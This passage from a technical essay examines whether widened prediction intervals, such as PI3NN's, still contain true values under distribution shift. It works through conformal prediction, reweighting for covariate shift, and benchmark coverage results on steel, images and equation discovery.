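| Noise contrastive priors | training towards a wide distribution at noisy inputs | one | yes | flight delays with few labels |
| Pseudo-inputs | training towards a high variance where density is low | three, plus a density estimate | yes | 24 regression datasets, with mixed results |
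| Orthonormal certificates | none; they give a separate score | one, plus a linear layer | no | average AUROC of 0.90 on images |
| Adaptive sampling | large output biases, checked against nearby data | two, plus a Gaussian process | no | four simulated problems, without a test of the wide start |

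## Whether a widened interval still contains the true value

An interval can widen enough to flag an unfamiliar input and still miss the true value if its centre is too far off. In PI3NN the centre comes from the network f, and initialising the residual networks to produce wide intervals does not correct f's errors far from the training data.

### Wide intervals around a wrong prediction

In the ten-input test, the target is an average of cubes. The cube of a normal variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 averages 2³ + 3 × 2 = 14, so the shift moves the average true value from 0 to 14. PI3NN's intervals become about 3.6 times as wide as usual, but whether they contain the true values depends on f. The three imagined versions of f below all have intervals that cover about 90% of familiar targets and widen by the same factor on the shifted inputs.

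| What f has learned | Average prediction, shifted inputs | Interval extends either side by | Approximate coverage, shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact function | 14 | 5.9 | nearly 100% |
| the best straight-line fit (0.3 × sum of inputs) | 6 | 7.4 | 50% |
| a constant | 0 | 9.3 | 20% |

All three would produce the same score and alarm. A real ReLU network continues in straight lines while the cubes curve upwards, so f's predictions are probably too low. Liu and colleagues judge this test by widths and scores, which don't depend on the true values, so coverage could be high or low.

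### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is the standard way to guarantee coverage. Suppose a user has nine held-out machines and wants 80% coverage.

1. Train the model on other machines.
2. Predict when each of the nine will fail, and sort the absolute errors. Say they are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 days.
3. Multiply the target by the number of held-out machines plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 12 days.
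4. For a new machine with a prediction of 50 days, output 38 to 62.

If the new machine is exchangeable with the nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors, so the chance that it is one of the eight smallest is 80%. This holds however bad the model is, because larger errors lead to wider intervals. With a 95% target, step 3 requires the tenth smallest of nine errors, which does not exist, so the interval must be infinite. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out machines.

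The guarantee holds on average over all the held-out sets the user might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020) prove a stronger guarantee in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*. From K candidate settings, they choose one that reaches the target coverage on n held-out points, and they show that the chance of true coverage falling more than ε below the target is at most K · exp(−2ε²n). With ten candidates and ε set to two percentage points, keeping that chance below 5% takes about 6,600 held-out points.

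Both guarantees assume that new data resembles the held-out data. If the user applies the intervals to older machines, on which every error is twice as large, the errors become 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 24 and 40 days. Only five of the nine are within 12 days, so coverage falls to 56%. The procedure does not detect this drop, because it fixed the 12 days using the old errors.

A shift in the inputs does not always reduce coverage. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) point out in *SteelAgent* that if a model is off by exactly one unit at every input, intervals that extend one unit either side of its prediction still contain the true value wherever the inputs move. Coverage depends on whether the errors grow faster than the intervals.

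### Correcting by a factor or by a constant

The basic method gives every interval the same width, which would remove PI3NN's widening on unfamiliar inputs. Other versions adjust intervals that already vary in width. Kivaranovic and colleagues train a network to output a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. For each held-out point, they calculate the factor by which the interval would have to stretch about the median to just reach the target. If the interval runs from 40 to 70 around a median of 50, a target of 80 requires a factor of 30/20 = 1.5. They then pick one of these factors by rank, as in step 3, and apply it to every interval. In their simulations the factor was typically 1 or more and approached 1 as the training set grew, as expected if it mainly corrects overfitting.

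In PI3NN, this correction multiplies both α and β by the same factor. Every width, including the mean training width, scales by that factor, so it cancels out of the confidence score. An additive correction, which moves each bound outwards or inwards by a constant, does not cancel.

| Correction | Mean training width | Width at an OOD input | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 36 | 0.28 |
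| multiply by 1.5 | 15 | 54 | 0.28 |
| add 2.5 on each side | 15 | 41 | 0.37 |
| subtract 2 on each side | 6 | 32 | 0.19 |

After adding 2.5 to each side of the interval, an alarm that sounds at scores below 0.3 would miss the OOD input. Neither type of correction changes the order of the widths, so the AUROC stays the same, and resetting the threshold restores the original detection performance. Separate factors for α and β could change the AUROC, because the share of the interval above the centre may differ between inputs.

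The multiplicative version suits PI3NN better, since it also enlarges the extra width on OOD inputs. But the correction uses only held-out points that resemble the training data, so we still don't know whether a width of 54 is enough at the OOD input.

### What theory rules out

The results of Vovk, of Lei and Wasserman, and of Barber and colleagues described in the first section show that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful coverage guarantee at every input or in every sizeable subgroup. Those results concern inputs that the training distribution can produce. The position is worse for inputs it cannot produce, because even the guarantee that the theorems consider would not apply to them.

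The cubic example shows why a widened interval can still miss the true value. Suppose one function equals x³ everywhere, and another equals x³ up to x = 4 and then continues along the tangent. With inputs between −4 and 4, both generate the same data, so any method must output the same interval for both at x = 7. The true averages at x = 7 are 343 and 208. An interval that contained both could still miss the average of a third function that matches them between −4 and 4 but rises to 3,000 at x = 7.

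An assumption about f can rule out such functions. If the user knows that the second derivative of f never exceeds 42 between 4 and 7, the curve can depart from its tangent at x = 4 by at most 42 × 3²/2 = 189 at x = 7. The true curve departs by 135. An interval that extends 189 either side of the tangent, plus an allowance for noise, is then certain to be wide enough. But the bound of 42 has to come from knowledge of the problem, because data below x = 4 can't supply it.

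Researchers have also looked for weaker guarantees that remain useful. Barber and colleagues consider restricted subgroups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. A modified split conformal method can guarantee coverage in all of these subgroups, but it widens the intervals by an amount that depends on how complex the collection of subgroups is. *PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead groups inputs by the model's prediction. For example, it checks that machines with a predicted life of 50 to 60 days have an average actual life in that range. The result can be precise, but it applies to an average rather than a single machine. Both approaches still assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

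### Reweighting for a known shift

When the input distribution changes in a known way, conformal prediction can compensate by giving more weight to held-out points of the kinds that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each point by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among training inputs.

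Suppose the machines with errors of 9, 12 and 20 days are old and the other six are young. Old machines make up a third of the original population but two thirds of the new one, so each old machine gets a weight of 2 and each young one a weight of 0.5, for a total of 9. The method also gives the new machine a weight and treats its error as infinite, because the true error is unknown. If the new machine is old, the total weight is 11, and an 80% interval must cover 8.8 of that. The six young machines and the old ones with errors of 9 and 12 days add up to only 7, so the interval has to extend to the next error, 20 days, instead of 12.

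With a 90% target, the interval would have to account for 9.9 of the total weight of 11. The held-out weights add up to less than that, so the method returns an infinite interval. This happens whenever the new input's weight exceeds a fraction 1 − T of the total, where T is the target. With 1,000 held-out points of average weight 1 and a 95% target, it happens at any input that is more than about 53 times as common in use as in training. Where the training density is zero, the weight is infinite and so is the interval. Reweighting cannot help where training data is absent because it can only reuse observed errors.

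Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of held-out points. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as (Σw)²/Σw², which is 81/13.5 = 6 for the nine machines. Worst-case guarantees can imply a much larger loss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which w is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds based on the largest weight treat the held-out set as about 21 times smaller, whereas the rule of thumb puts the loss at only about 17%.

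Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using linear regression and a 90% target. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of points without a shift and 82.2% with one. Reweighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights that a classifier estimated from unlabelled inputs. But they created the shift by resampling existing measurements, so no new input fell outside the region of the original data.

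Lawal and colleagues tested the method under harsher conditions. On their hardest shifts, it returned infinite intervals for 85% of points on average. Supplying exact weights instead of estimated ones did not reduce the number of infinite intervals, which resulted from small effective sample sizes. On the concrete data, the method returned only a few finite intervals, and 67% of them contained the true value, against a target of 95%.

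### Coverage measured under shift

Volkov and colleagues examined 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel, in megapascals (MPa). They used a conformal version of quantile regression with boosted decision trees and compared four ways of choosing the test data. The last column gives the typical error of a separately fitted model of the same kind.

| Data held out | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) | Typical error (MPa) |
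|---|---|---|---|
| random records | 91.0% | 378 | 114 |
| whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 | 175 |
| whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 | 218 |
| whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 | 277 |

On held-out sources, coverage fell 52.4 percentage points short of the target. The intervals were only 9% wider than on the random split, while the typical error more than doubled. A new source may also measure or record strength differently, so probably more than the inputs changed.

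The shortfall matters for decisions. For one alloy, the system predicts a strength of 1,746 MPa, with an interval of 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. By assuming normal errors, it can convert such an interval into a probability that the alloy meets a specification. For a minimum strength of 1,600 MPa, that probability is 89%. It would be about 70% with a standard deviation of 277 MPa, the typical error on held-out sources.

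Volkov and colleagues suggest tracking coverage as true values arrive and investigating if it drops below, for example, 85%. If true coverage is 90% and the errors are independent, coverage in a batch of 100 measurements will fall below 85% by chance about 4% of the time. If true coverage is 37.6%, practically every batch will fall below 85%. Unlike monitoring interval width, this check requires true values, but it measures coverage directly.

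The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues suggests that the steel intervals hardly widened because intervals from decision trees stop changing beyond the training range. With a 95% coverage target, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of familiar points on each of seven engineering datasets. On the hardest shifts, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval averaged between 40% and 75% coverage. Some Gaussian process intervals reached full coverage, but only by becoming twice as wide as the range of the target variable. Tuning on the training distribution did not help, because its gains there did not predict gains under hard shift.

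The ensemble result is the clearest example of a good warning with poor coverage. The intervals were wider for worse predictions, so a user could have relied on them to decide which predictions to check, but they were too narrow overall to contain the true values reliably.

Results on images are similar. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* tests ten methods with a 90% target, after an additive conformal correction on validation data. The five methods that give an interval for every input all covered close to 90% of test images when there was no shift, but none reached 90% on any of the six real-world datasets. Coverage was 82% to 89% where the shift was mild. It was 60% to 80% for estimates of the volume of the heart's left ventricle when the test images showed the heart at its fullest instead of after contraction. Coverage also fell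 with each step when the researchers gradually increased an artificial shift.

The benchmark also measures how much rejecting unfamiliar inputs helps. One method scores each image by how unusual its features are and withholds a prediction if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of validation scores.

| Test | Coverage, all images | Share answered | Coverage, answered | Implied coverage, rejected |
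|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells, wider range of counts | 54% | 54% | 89% | 13% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% | 68% |

The last column follows from the other three. In the cell images, the alarm flagged the inputs whose intervals missed the true value. In the heart images, it rejected 29% of inputs, but their intervals were nearly as good as those of the inputs it accepted. Most failures were among the accepted images. The researchers do not know why the method works so much better on artificial images, but suggest that real images may need better models of what is familiar.

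A later paper, *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026), reuses the heart data and considers a shift between the data used to train the model and the data used for both calibration and testing. The calibration points then come from the new distribution, so they are again exchangeable with the test points. This avoids the problem, but only for users who can collect true values after the shift.

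The most encouraging figures come from *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026), which uses a language model to propose formulas for a dataset, fits their coefficients and keeps up to 24 of the best. Formulas that agree on the data may diverge beyond it. For each held-out point, the method divides the prediction error by the spread of the formulas at that input, then chooses a multiplier from the ranked ratios. The interval's width is set by multiplying the spread by this number, which is a multiplicative conformal correction. The paper compares these intervals with fixed-width conformal intervals around the same predictions on 109 problems, with a 90% coverage target. The table gives average coverage beyond the training range for three ways of finding the formulas.

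| Source of the formulas | Fixed width | Width from disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| their search, with feedback on earlier fits | 63% | 96% |
| LLM-SR, an earlier language-model search | 64% | 93% |
| Ensemble-SINDy, which uses no language model | 37% | 76% |

Within the training range, coverage stayed close to 90% for both kinds of interval. With the first search, the number of problems with at least 88% coverage beyond the range rose from 58 to 100. On problems where both kinds reached the target, their widths beyond the training range did not differ significantly, so the extra coverage did not come from making every interval wider.

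This is good evidence that a well-chosen source of extra width can restore much of the lost coverage. It supports using disagreement between formulas more than it supports wide output biases, because the formulas diverge in ways that resemble the possible errors, whereas an initial bias is unrelated to how f extrapolates. The setting was also favourable, because the data came from equations and some of the candidate formulas were therefore often close to the truth. Cham and colleagues also had to flatten the formulas' weights, because weighting each formula by how well the data supported it put nearly all the weight on one formula and left almost no disagreement.

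### Inputs chosen by a search

Engineers often use a model to search for good inputs, such as a strong alloy or a protein that binds well. The interval for the input they select can miss the true value too often, even when the search stays within the training distribution. Suppose 1,000 alloys all have a true strength of 100, and the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5. Intervals that extend 9.8 either side of the prediction contain the true strength for 95% of the alloys. But the alloy with the highest prediction is the one with the largest positive error, about 16 on average, so its interval almost never contains 100. If the true strengths also vary, with a standard deviation of 10, the top alloy ranks first partly because it is stronger, and its interval contains its true strength about 70% of the time.

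One remedy is to search for the highest lower bound instead, which penalises wide intervals. This search tends to select inputs where the prediction is too high and the interval is too narrow. If one network produces both, an input that distorts its internal features may cause both errors at once, and the search should be particularly effective at finding such inputs. Separate networks or ensembles make such inputs harder to find, but a search that uses their uncertainty estimates can still select inputs where those estimates are wrong.

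PI3NN uses separate networks for the prediction and the interval width, although in the streamflow study they shared the LSTM's features. Its widths could still be unreliable for some inputs. A search that rewarded narrow intervals would tend to find inputs like those just beyond the training point in the simplified model, where the interval is narrow and the confidence score doesn't identify the input as unfamiliar.

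None of the tests of PI3NN used inputs found by a search, so the evidence is indirect. Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network, and these digits strengthened its features, whereas most unfamiliar images weakened them. Inputs found by a search can therefore behave differently from other unfamiliar inputs, and PI3NN may detect them less well than it detects shifted flights or wet years.

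*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) addresses the case where a trained model proposes new proteins. Ordinary reweighting assumes that new inputs are independent of the training data, but here the training data shaped the model that chose them. The paper extends conformal prediction to handle this dependence and proves coverage for any regression model. But the guarantee is again an average, over the inputs that the search might propose, and the method builds on the same likelihood ratios. If the search moves to proteins unlike any in the data, there are no comparable errors to reweight, and only laboratory measurements can show whether the intervals contain the true values.
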